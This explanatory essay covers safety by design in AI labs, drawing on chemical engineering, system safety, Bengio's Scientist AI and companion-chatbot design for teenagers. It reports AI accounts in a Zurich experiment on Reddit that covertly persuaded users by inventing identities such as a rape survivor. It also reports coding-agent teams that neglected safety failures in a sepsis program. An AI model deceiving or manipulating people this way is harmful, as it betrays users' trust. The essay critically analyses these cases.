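# Safety by design in AI development: how social scientists and the public can shape or stop a lab's research

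## Background: how a lab chooses its research and who has a say

Safety by design means removing or reducing hazards through early choices about what to build and how, instead of relying on protections added later. In an AI lab, the earliest of these choices is whether to take up a research venture, which is any line of work the lab funds and staffs, from a single experiment to a new kind of model. Executives and technical staff make most of these choices. Cross-disciplinary input is the advice, evidence or decisions that people outside the technical team contribute, whether they are psychologists, sociologists, lawyers, ethicists or members of the public affected by the result.

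### The origin in chemical engineering

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England, which processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. It killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reports that 1,821 homes were significantly damaged. About two months earlier, staff had found a crack in one of the plant's six reactors. They removed that reactor and connected the ones on either side with a bypass pipe to keep production going, but the pipe ruptured. According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, an account by the British safety regulator HSE, nobody had made a drawing of the bypass or pressure-tested it, and the staff had done only limited calculations.

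Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked why the plant held so much that could leak, a less obvious question than how to check makeshift pipes. Each pass through the reactors converted only a little of the cyclohexane, so the plant recirculated the rest and kept a large stock of it hot and under pressure. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz wrote that most of the raw material got a series of "free rides". A more efficient process would have needed less of it. Kletz made this argument in a 1977 lecture and a 1978 paper, both titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, most commentators and the official inquiry had overlooked the point. Flavell-While's profile *Trevor Kletz* reports that most plant designers were confident they could control hazards and had also given little thought to the size of their stocks.

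Kletz's explanation does not replace the regulator's. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd still consider the bad engineering of the bypass the principal cause. They argue that the same rupture would have done far less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane or the control room had been further away.

In this vocabulary, a hazard is a property of a material or process that can cause harm, such as chlorine's toxicity when breathed in. Engineers can control a hazard or avoid it. Kletz illustrated the difference with fire. A water spray is an active control because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Insulation is a passive control because it doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. Using a non-flammable material avoids the hazard because there is nothing to burn. In CEP (2012),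 a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Dennis Hendershot adds procedural measures, such as operating rules and training, and accepts that any real plant needs all of these. For an AI lab, the matching contrast is between a model that never acquires a dangerous ability and one that has the ability behind a filter.

Chemical engineers call the idea inherently safer design, with the stress on "safer". Kletz wanted every new design to aim for small stocks of hazardous material, but he did not want to ban large ones, and he warned that the approach would not guarantee complete safety. Some hazards cannot be removed because the product depends on them. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. Removing one hazard can also introduce another, so a claim of inherent safety means little unless someone names the hazard.

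Uptake was slow, more for organisational reasons than chemical ones. Kletz's example, from around 1990, was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation that could halve the cost of the equipment. Few were in use, even in the company that invented it. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, and project engineers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small relative to the whole budget. Companies had also reorganised around separate businesses, so they often had no central department to pay for a trial. A safer option may need a sponsor whose own project is not at stake, and an AI lab that ranks its projects against one another can just as easily lack one.

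### The decisions in an AI project

An AI project passes through roughly seven decisions. Labs differ, and teams loop back, but the usual order and the usual deciders are these.

| Decision | Who normally makes it | What a later change involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | Researchers propose, research heads select | Very little before work starts |
| Funding and staffing | Executives in a company; grant funders and lead researchers in a university | Moving people and computing power, and writing off work already done |
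| Data | The technical team, often with hired annotators who label it | Collecting or relabelling data, then training again |
| Training objective (what training rewards the model for) | The technical team | Training again, sometimes on new data |
| Testing | The team, safety staff, sometimes outside testers | More tests cost little; acting on a bad result can mean redoing any earlier step |
| Publication | The authors and their managers, then journal or conference reviewers | Nobody can recall a method that others have read |
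| Release | Executives, with product, legal and safety staff | Withdrawing something that users and other products rely on |

The decisions in the top two rows shape much of what follows, and in a company very few people make them. In the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (Core Memory, 2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months. They rank the projects, and the ranking determines how computing power is allocated. The research staff numbered about 500. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers there apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models were often refused or given too little to test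 their ideas. Chen denied that long-term research was losing out and said that it still used most of the company's computing power. On either account, a sociologist who wants a say in which projects begin has to influence that ranking or the people who prepare for it.

Funders and journals also have a say in university research, because they can reject proposals and papers that ignore its social effects. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that review research for risks to participants, mostly do not consider effects on anyone else.

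Changing a project gets harder over time because each decision builds on earlier ones. Suppose a lab tests a speech recogniser and finds that it garbles the words of people who stutter. If the training recordings lacked such speech, the team has to collect and label some, retrain the system and repeat the tests. Had someone raised the problem when the team was choosing its data, the team would only have had to add such speech to the recordings it planned to collect. Murphy and Ackroyd describe the same problem in chemical plants, where a late change of solvent or raw material is often difficult. After release, other people's investments in the technology make change harder still. Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022), an article on a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of third-party cookies, the small markers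 that record what a visitor does on a website. Their designers meant them to make online shopping easier. Data harvesters then used them to follow people around the web, and by that time cookies were a universal standard.

A lab also knows least about what it is making at the start. John Hennessy, a member of the National Academies committee and chairman of Google's parent company, concedes in the Stanford HAI article that developers cannot prevent every misuse of a technology with so many possible uses. The rising cost of change is therefore a reason for labs to start early, but they should also continue after that. Hendershot advised in CEP that the best chances for change come during research and development, but that it is never too late to make a useful one.

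### What people outside the technical team know

Social scientists know how groups behave, including groups of well-meaning members. One of the best-known findings of social psychology is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less likely to step in when several people could. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same pattern in AI agents. They asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents running on the same model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and there was hardly any gap with two more. Agents in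 teams tended to do their own part of the job and not address failures of the whole system.

The gap closed reliably when one agent was named safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. Having the agents check one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably close it. An engineer would naturally add more review of this kind, but someone who studies organisations might well have started with a safety lead and written requirements.

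The sepsis task also raises a question that an ethicist would notice immediately. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Srinivasan and colleagues set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which raises the average to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily. An average of $1,000 allows treatment for only 14, so at least half of those with sepsis would go home and die. The records are synthetic and the goals conflict on purpose, but real triage systems face milder versions of this problem.

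An engineer may treat the balance between the two goals as a setting to tune. Ethicists are useful because they notice that someone is choosing a price for a life, though they have no special knowledge of what that price should be. They will ask who has the right to make that choice, whether the patients know about it, and whether the people harmed by the errors are also the ones who save the money.

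People affected by a system know things about their own lives that no dataset records. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, worked with people who stutter to write rules for labelling recordings of their speech. Participants said they use pauses and changes in breathing to recognise a stutter and identify its type. Developers of speech recognition commonly cut these stretches from their training recordings as empty. The largest English collection of stuttered speech was labelled by annotators who had learned the categories from written descriptions and sample clips. When two researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 clips from that collection, they changed the labels on more than a quarter, partly because the annotators had marked ordinary pauses and filler words as stuttering. One of the two, Wu, is also an author of the new rules. Tang and colleagues found that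 even people who stutter and specialist clinicians often hear the same recording differently, so some of the changed labels reflect disagreement rather than error.

Affected people also want different things. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The therapists wanted transcripts of exactly what a speaker said, including repetitions, because they use them for assessment. People who stutter preferred transcripts of what they had meant to say. However, *Cripping AI* (2026) reports that many people who stutter would like the option of word-for-word captions, to help make stuttering normal. A lab that invited only one representative could have heard any of these answers.

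A lab that consults nobody still makes a choice, usually without noticing. Toyin and colleagues also reviewed 228 research papers on stuttered speech and found that researchers working on transcription mostly aimed to capture the speaker's intended words, often without acknowledging that this was a choice. Fewer than 20% of the papers reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with therapists. That collaboration was mostly on gathering and preparing data (the third row of the table above), after the researchers had settled the research question and the funding.

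### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research that tries to bring such knowledge in earlier. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, gave it the form that most later work uses, with four dimensions:

- Anticipation: researchers describe the effects their work might have, intended or not, without pretending to predict them.
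- Reflection: they examine their own purposes, assumptions and areas of ignorance.
- Inclusion: they open those questions to other disciplines and to the public.
- Responsiveness: they change the direction of the work in the light of what they have learned.

EPSRC, the British public funder of engineering and physical science, recommends that all its researchers follow a version of this approach, in which they anticipate, reflect, engage and act. It does not prescribe how to do this, and it accepts that a detailed exercise may be premature or even unwarranted for some research. That flexibility suits a funder of very different fields, but it also makes it easy for researchers to hold a workshop, write it up and carry on as before. The approach is popular, but it is less clear whether it changes what researchers build. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed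 and interviewed the council's researchers, began from the scarcity of empirical work on this question.

### Three tests of influence

Responsiveness is the dimension that separates influence from consultation, and three questions help to judge it in any particular case.

1. Did the advice come before the decision? Advice on a model that is about to ship can alter the release, but hardly the choice to build it.
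2. Did the decision change? This needs some record of what the lab meant to do beforehand. Without one, a lab can present its original plan as the fruit of consultation.
3. Did the change last? A new chief executive, a rival's product or a reorganisation can undo it within months.

A case can pass all three and still mislead, because something else may have caused the change. A lab that drops a project after an ethicist objects may have done so because of its cost. Where executives rank 300 projects every month or two, some lose their funding each time, and a few of those will have had critics. Dated minutes that give the reasons help to distinguish the two explanations, and so does comparing the project with similar ones that drew no criticism. The evidence is strongest when the lab gave up something it plainly wanted and could afford. It is also possible to miss the advisers' influence,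 because a researcher who expects an objection may never propose the project, which leaves no record.

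## Designing safety into an AI system from the start

An adviser who reaches a team before the decision still needs something specific to ask for. Chemical engineers who took up Kletz's idea sorted the possible requests into four strategies. Minimising means keeping less of a hazardous substance, for example by working in smaller batches. Substituting means using something less hazardous, such as water and detergent in place of a flammable solvent. Moderating means keeping the substance in a weaker form, diluted or cold. Simplifying means removing features that make mistakes likely, instead of the usual response of adding equipment to catch the mistakes.

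An AI developer has similar choices.

| Strategy | Data and capabilities | Autonomy and access | Interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise | Leave dangerous material out of the training data; store fewer conversations | Give an agent only the files and permissions a task needs | Ask users for less personal information |
| Substitute | Train a narrow model in place of a general one | Let the system draft an email and a person send it | Offer a search box where nobody needs a chat |
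| Moderate | Store summaries in place of full transcripts | Limit how long an agent runs unattended; open access to a small group first | Use a neutral tone and no human name |
| Simplify | Drop data sources that nobody can check | Remove tools that the purpose does not require | Offer one mode with a clear purpose |

The rows are not sharply distinct, and it matters little which label a change gets. The strategies are useful as reminders, because a team used to adding filters can forget that it could also leave something out of the system.

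### A companion chatbot that teenagers may use

Suppose a company plans a chatbot that offers friendship. It will have a name and a life story, remember what users confide, and message them when they have been away. It is meant for adults, but teenagers may use it too. The company should follow the usual safety plan and add a filter that blocks sexual content and instructions for self-harm. But such a filter checks messages one at a time, and much of what worries psychologists about this product builds up over months, in messages that are harmless individually.

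*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert opinion, reports that adolescents become sensitive to social rewards before their impulse control matures, and that they learn to get along with people partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection. When a friend reacts unexpectedly, they revise their assumptions. A chatbot that always agrees deprives them of this practice, but an engineer could easily read its agreeableness as a sign of quality because users like it. The synthesis also cites a study in which friend-like chatbots appealed most to adolescents with more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and peers, so rising use of such a product may be a warning sign.

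Engineers have missed facts about users before. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. The designers had not made sure that the devices were accurate on darker skin, and during the Covid pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

Minimising would start with the chatbot's memory. If the company keeps nothing after a conversation ends, it has no record of a teenager's moods and quarrels that could leak or help it sell them things when they are vulnerable. A filter on the replies would leave that record in place. But a chatbot without memory cannot detect that someone has sounded worse every night for a fortnight. Neugnot-Cerioli also points out that researchers could learn from such data.

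Instead of a companion, a lab might build a coach that helps a teenager rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose, and a large field experiment in education offers some support. High-school students did better at mathematics practice with a tutor built on GPT-4. Once they lost access, those who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse, but a tutor that gave hints reduced this harm. The result may not carry over to friendship. But adding a filter to the companion would not change its aim, and if revenue depends on return visits, staff will keep tuning the chatbot so that users miss it.

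The team could simplify the chatbot by dropping its life story. A chatbot with an invented childhood needs repeated notices that it is not a person, and Neugnot-Cerioli reports that many teenagers know this and still feel that they are talking to someone. The team could also drop the unprompted messages and any user-designed characters, since each would need its own rules and tests.

### The two-day workshop

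Moderating the chatbot means reducing its human-like behaviour, which is where the psychologists had the most to add. Neugnot-Cerioli and colleagues ran a two-day workshop, the iRAISE Lab, for industry product, safety and design staff, child-safety organisations and academic researchers. It opened with briefings on child development and children's rights. Small groups then wrote and compared replies to realistic messages from teenagers, and in a final session participants identified where they agreed.

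In one exercise, groups replied to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both versions of the reply suggested a calm talk and gave the same wording for it. The cooler version added only that the teenager should set a boundary if the problem continued and talk to a trusted adult if stuck. The warmer version included an invented memory of jealousy at the same age and ended by asking the teenager to report what the friend said, so that they could plan the next message together.

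Participants consistently judged the warmer style riskier, yet a filter for harmful content would pass both replies. The comparison is less clean than the synthesis suggests, because the replies differ in advice as well as tone, and only the cooler one mentions a trusted adult.

The workshop agreed on seven limits for users under 18. A chatbot should not take a sexual or romantic role, encourage exclusive reliance on itself, obscure the fact that it is not human, agree with the user by default, or use tricks that make it hard to leave. It should be cautious when a message gives little context, and it should direct anyone who discloses self-harm to human help. A team can leave out most of the unwanted behaviors at the design stage. Self-harm calls for an added protection, because no design choice will stop a distressed teenager from raising the subject.

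Participants did not settle how warm the AI system should be. Warmth can encourage a teenager to seek help, but it can also increase dependence. Participants also disagreed over phrases such as "I want to help", which imply that the system has intentions.

Neugnot-Cerioli presents the results as a prototype. The participants played the chatbot themselves, so the replies may not match what real products would say, and the exercise could not show long-term effects. Young people had no settled role in the method or the decisions. The team began with questions that companies were already asking, such as how human a persona should feel. That made the answers easier for product staff to use, but it also meant the work started after teenagers were already using the products, which is late by the first test of influence.

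### System safety

A chatbot redesigned along these lines could still do harm, for instance if nobody answers the helpline it recommends. System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with such failures. Nancy Leveson pioneered it for machines partly controlled by software, and Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied it to AI. On this view, safety depends on how the model, users, staff, rules and institutions work together, and it can fail even when each part works as specified.

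*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses seven of Leveson's lessons, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of a reliable system that is unsafe and an unreliable one that is used safely. An accurate face recognition system reliably does harm when people use it to persecute a group. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. A companion chatbot could also be reliable but unsafe if it gave a teenager sound advice every time and still left them with no other confidant.

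Leveson therefore asks designers to begin with hazards, which she defines as system states that lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. For the chatbot, one hazard would be that a teenager in danger has told it and nobody else. Her second lesson is to write constraints that keep the system out of such states, because a search for the chain of events behind an accident tends to stop at a technical fault or a human error. One constraint might be that whenever a user discloses self-harm, the system offers contact with a person on duty. Much of that lies outside the software, since someone has to employ that person.

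Dobbe illustrates the point with a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry against a bright sky. US investigators also blamed Autopilot's design, which let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

The third lesson is that low probabilities are a poor way to express safety, because an average can hide the situations that matter. Dobbe proposes checking that whoever or whatever controls a process has a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of the process. The companion chatbot does badly on observation because it receives text and has no direct way to find out whether the user is 13 or has spoken to anyone else that week. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities using a risk classification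 system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled what a false accusation would do to a family.

Fourth, an operator's surroundings lead to the operator's errors. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the press focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for poor oversight and for not adequately addressing the complacency that automation causes. Focusing on the driver is like blaming a 14-year-old for ignoring the age limit in the chatbot company's terms of service.

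The fifth lesson is about what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits, so developers keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. She traces nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The risk is greater when the people who know the users are far from the people who write the software, as they would be if the chatbot company rented its model from a large lab.

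Systems also drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. A company that launched its chatbot without unprompted messages may add them after a bad quarter, and the change would fail the third test of influence. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and a reporting system. These depend on the seventh lesson, that blame is the enemy of safety, because staff who fear punishment do not report problems. A company can handle reports separately from performance reviews and let staff help decide who will judge them.

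The accidents in Dobbe's chapter show how harm arose, but comparing companies that used the method with companies that did not would provide stronger evidence for it. Dobbe also accepts that AI's flexibility makes the method hard to apply. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to a related trend of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They want the field to include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. Dobbe's version of safety engineering already covers discrimination and legal rights, so the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to.

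### Guaranteed safe AI

Some computer scientists use "safety by design" in a much stricter sense, to mean that a system has a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. The usual scheme for this guaranteed safe AI has three parts: a world model, which describes how actions affect the surroundings; a specification, which sets out what must not happen; and a verifier. The verifier checks each plan or program the AI proposes against the world model and the specification, and passes it only with a proof that it is safe or a proven limit on the chance of failure.

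Verification by software suits tasks for which someone can write down both the physics and the forbidden outcomes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on turning some of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that software can verify. It gives the example of a physicist who could program an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. Companionship is more like recognising one's mother, because software can't check for emotional dependence without an exact definition of it.

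Guarantees about the software around a model are easier to get. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the program through which a model acts. These properties hold whatever the model outputs, provided that the deployed program matches the one in the proof. A company could in principle prove that its chatbot never sends a message at night, but such a proof would not show that the chatbot's replies are good for anyone.

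The obstacles are larger for the model itself. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), neural networks are so hard to prove safe that most approaches of this type avoid them or depart far from standard training. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and warns that a world model's accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. The field is still at the research stage. In September 2026, the *Funded projects* page of Britain's research agency ARIA still listed funding for its Safeguarded AI programme as open.

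### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove one hazard, an AI that pursues its own goals. His non-profit LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals, and affordances (the ability to act). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first proposed a system that keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. This "Scientist AI" develops theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In Kletz's terms, this is substitution, because a predictor replaces an agent.

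*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design for an AI system. The first stage rewrites the training text so that "X is true" becomes "this author wrote that X is true", unless X is a direct measurement, a proof or something similar. The model then has to explain why people write what they write, and is not rewarded for imitating them. In the second stage, developers train the model towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign, given the data and some starting assumptions. They never adjust it based on what happened in the world after it gave an answer. In the third stage, separate code uses the predictions. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be than if the system gave no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase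 is too large.

The safety argument rests on an inequality:

*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Training could produce any of a vast number of predictors. Bengio and colleagues group these by how far they fall short of the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

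Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because a serious, planned harm would require many false reassurances that all fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards a prediction for its effects. A capable network might still develop an internal goal, but they argue that it would have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

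The bound therefore depends on the sizes of C and R, which are supported by argument rather than measurement. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test the assumptions. The rewriting stage is so far a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner could infer from the data, so it would miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

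A Scientist AI would be an odd choice for a companion, but LawZero also wants to use it as a guardrail that blocks harmful replies from other systems. However safe the Scientist AI's own design, it would only be an added control on the teenage chatbot, which would still have its invented childhood and still draw users back. The guardrail's operators would also have to name the harms it should estimate, and they could hardly define slow emotional dependence without psychologists.

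In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million for the work, according to LawZero (2026). Two months later Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still being built. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests combining the system with the proof-based approach. The resulting "Engineer AI" would design devices and supply safety proofs for ordinary software to check.

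### What regulators mean by it

Regulators' versions of safety by design are closer to the psychologists' concerns than to proofs. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, has issued voluntary Safety by Design guidance based on three principles. Providers should take responsibility for safety, users should have control over their experience, and companies should be open and accountable. The guidance asks companies to anticipate harm before release, but a company can act on the first principle either by changing the product or by hiring moderators. Australia has since added binding industry codes that cover companion chatbots, but these mainly concern children's exposure to content such as sexual material and encouragement of self-harm.

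The British data regulator's Children's Code has statutory backing and deals more directly with design. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, even if they are not the intended customers. Its standards include high privacy settings by default, as little data collection as possible, and no nudges that lead children to give up more data. These standards apply the strategy of minimising to data. They would limit what the chatbot remembers but have less effect on its persona.

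California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, takes the opposite approach. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. A company could add these protections while leaving the chatbot's life story and memory in place.

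The EU's AI Act comes closest to Kletz's order of preference. Developers of high-risk systems will have to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and then inform and train the people who deploy the system. The Act does not list companionship as a high-risk use, but it bans systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways. A lab could voluntarily adopt the same order for any product.

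### The objection that a general model has no fixed use

Unlike a chemical plant, which makes a known product, a general-purpose model does whatever its users ask. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats this open-endedness as the main difference between frontier AI and conventional tools. One objection to safety by design is that designers cannot remove hazards in advance if nobody has specified the uses, so they have to rely on filters, monitoring and later repairs.

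Dobbe accepts the premise and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Where safety is critical, Dobbe would often have developers build simpler models for stated purposes. This large-scale substitution gives up much of what people value in general-purpose systems. A well-designed AI coach for teenagers also wouldn't stop them from using the general chatbot on the same phone.

Neugnot-Cerioli responds by setting rules for behaviour instead of types of product, because a general chatbot can become a companion in private. A developer can stop a chatbot from claiming it had a childhood without knowing whether the user wants help with homework or a breakup. Rules about tone are harder to set, since the same warmth may be fine in a lesson and worrying in a conversation about loneliness. Workshop participants did not agree on whether their limits should cover general systems. If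 a company applied the limits to everyone, adults would get a less warm product than many of them want. Applying them only to minors would require age checks, which can mean collecting more of the personal data the company was trying to minimise.

A model without a fixed use can still have known uses. In a US survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT. Dobbe argues that once a developer can foresee a problem, lay users should not be responsible for preventing it. The lack of a fixed use is a sound objection to claims that a general model is safe for every purpose, but a weak one to a request to remove a specific hazard from a use that the company can see in its own figures. The objection is strongest when the hazard and the benefit come from the same ability. For example, knowledge of viruses can help both vaccine makers and attackers. A redesign may not be enough in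 such cases, and the lab has to decide whether to develop the ability at all.

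## Deciding which research should not be done

Most arguments that a lab should not do a piece of research rest on one of four grounds, and each ground needs its own evidence.

| Ground | Test question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experiment harms people | Could the work hurt someone even if nobody ever used the result? | Trying an untested therapy chatbot on people in crisis |
| The result is mainly useful for harm | Who would want the result, and what would most of them do with it? | Software that undresses people in photographs |
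| The aim is wrong or has no scientific basis | Would complete success be a good thing, and is there any reason to expect it? | Inferring sexual orientation from a face |
| Those affected have not consented to the risk | Have the people who carry the risk agreed to it, or could someone who speaks for them have refused? | Experimenting on members of an online forum without telling them |

The third ground combines two faults that often occur together. *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on research ethics committees, lists image-recognition projects that passed institutional review even though they claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a detector of it would be dangerous if it were accurate, and also if it were inaccurate but the police believed it.

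Harm and consent are also separate questions. Volunteers in a drug trial may agree to be made ill, and someone can be used in an experiment without permission and not be hurt. When the risk falls on millions of people, researchers can't ask each of them for consent, so the practical question is whether anyone who could reasonably speak for them had a chance to say no.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

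Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to change it. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a public record of people saying they changed their minds.

The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a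 model picked the best by knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

About 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those in the third condition, compared with 3% of human replies. These figures are weaker than they look because the team counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, excluding those later deleted, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later. The gap between 18% and 17% is also well within the margin of error, so the draft shows no measurable gain from the profiling, which was among the most intrusive parts of the design.

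The accounts also claimed invented identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 archived comments, using a language model to label them and checking samples by hand. They found that the account claimed an identity or experience of its own in about 43% of them. The forum's moderators gave examples in an announcement, available as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Someone on the team therefore read the invented story of statutory rape and saw nothing wrong with it, perhaps because they were checking for dangerous content and not for lies.

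The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences had reviewed the plan in advance as part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The use of chatbots in online forums was one of the project's four studies, according to The Washington Post (2025). The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging", a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its non-binding advice to the researchers was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

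The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so following the committee's last piece of advice would have ruled out the experiment, though the committee did not refuse it. The advice came before the decision, which meets the first test of influence, but the researchers went ahead anyway. The moderators add that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

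The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said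 it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The moderators' private complaint had achieved much less, but the publicity and the legal threat came so close together that it is hard to say which worked.

The fourth ground clearly applies. These people had asked strangers to argue with them, which is the researchers' best defense, but they had not asked anyone to guess their ethnicity or invent a rape to win the argument. The moderators could have answered on their behalf, and say they would have declined.

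The first ground applies less clearly, because nobody has documented a lasting injury to a particular member. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, was more worried about the forum itself, since members who suspect they are talking to bots may stop trusting it. Jaidka and Ahmed think ethics rules centred on individual consent can miss this kind of harm.

The other two grounds hardly apply, because it is reasonable to want to know how persuasive AI is, and platforms could use the answer to defend themselves. The objection was to the method, so it matters whether another method was available.

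For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and paid registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted opinions in another group by 0.36. Basic income rarely came up in the covert group, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts about economic news.

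These participants did not know what the chatbot was trying to do, so some deception remained, but they had signed up and nobody impersonated a rape survivor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers likewise obtained informed consent from everyone without telling them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The Zurich team did gain some realism, since neither study reproduces a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds. But few people invite persuasion elsewhere, which limits how far the Zurich result applies to covert persuasion outside such forums.

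### The case against fully autonomous agents

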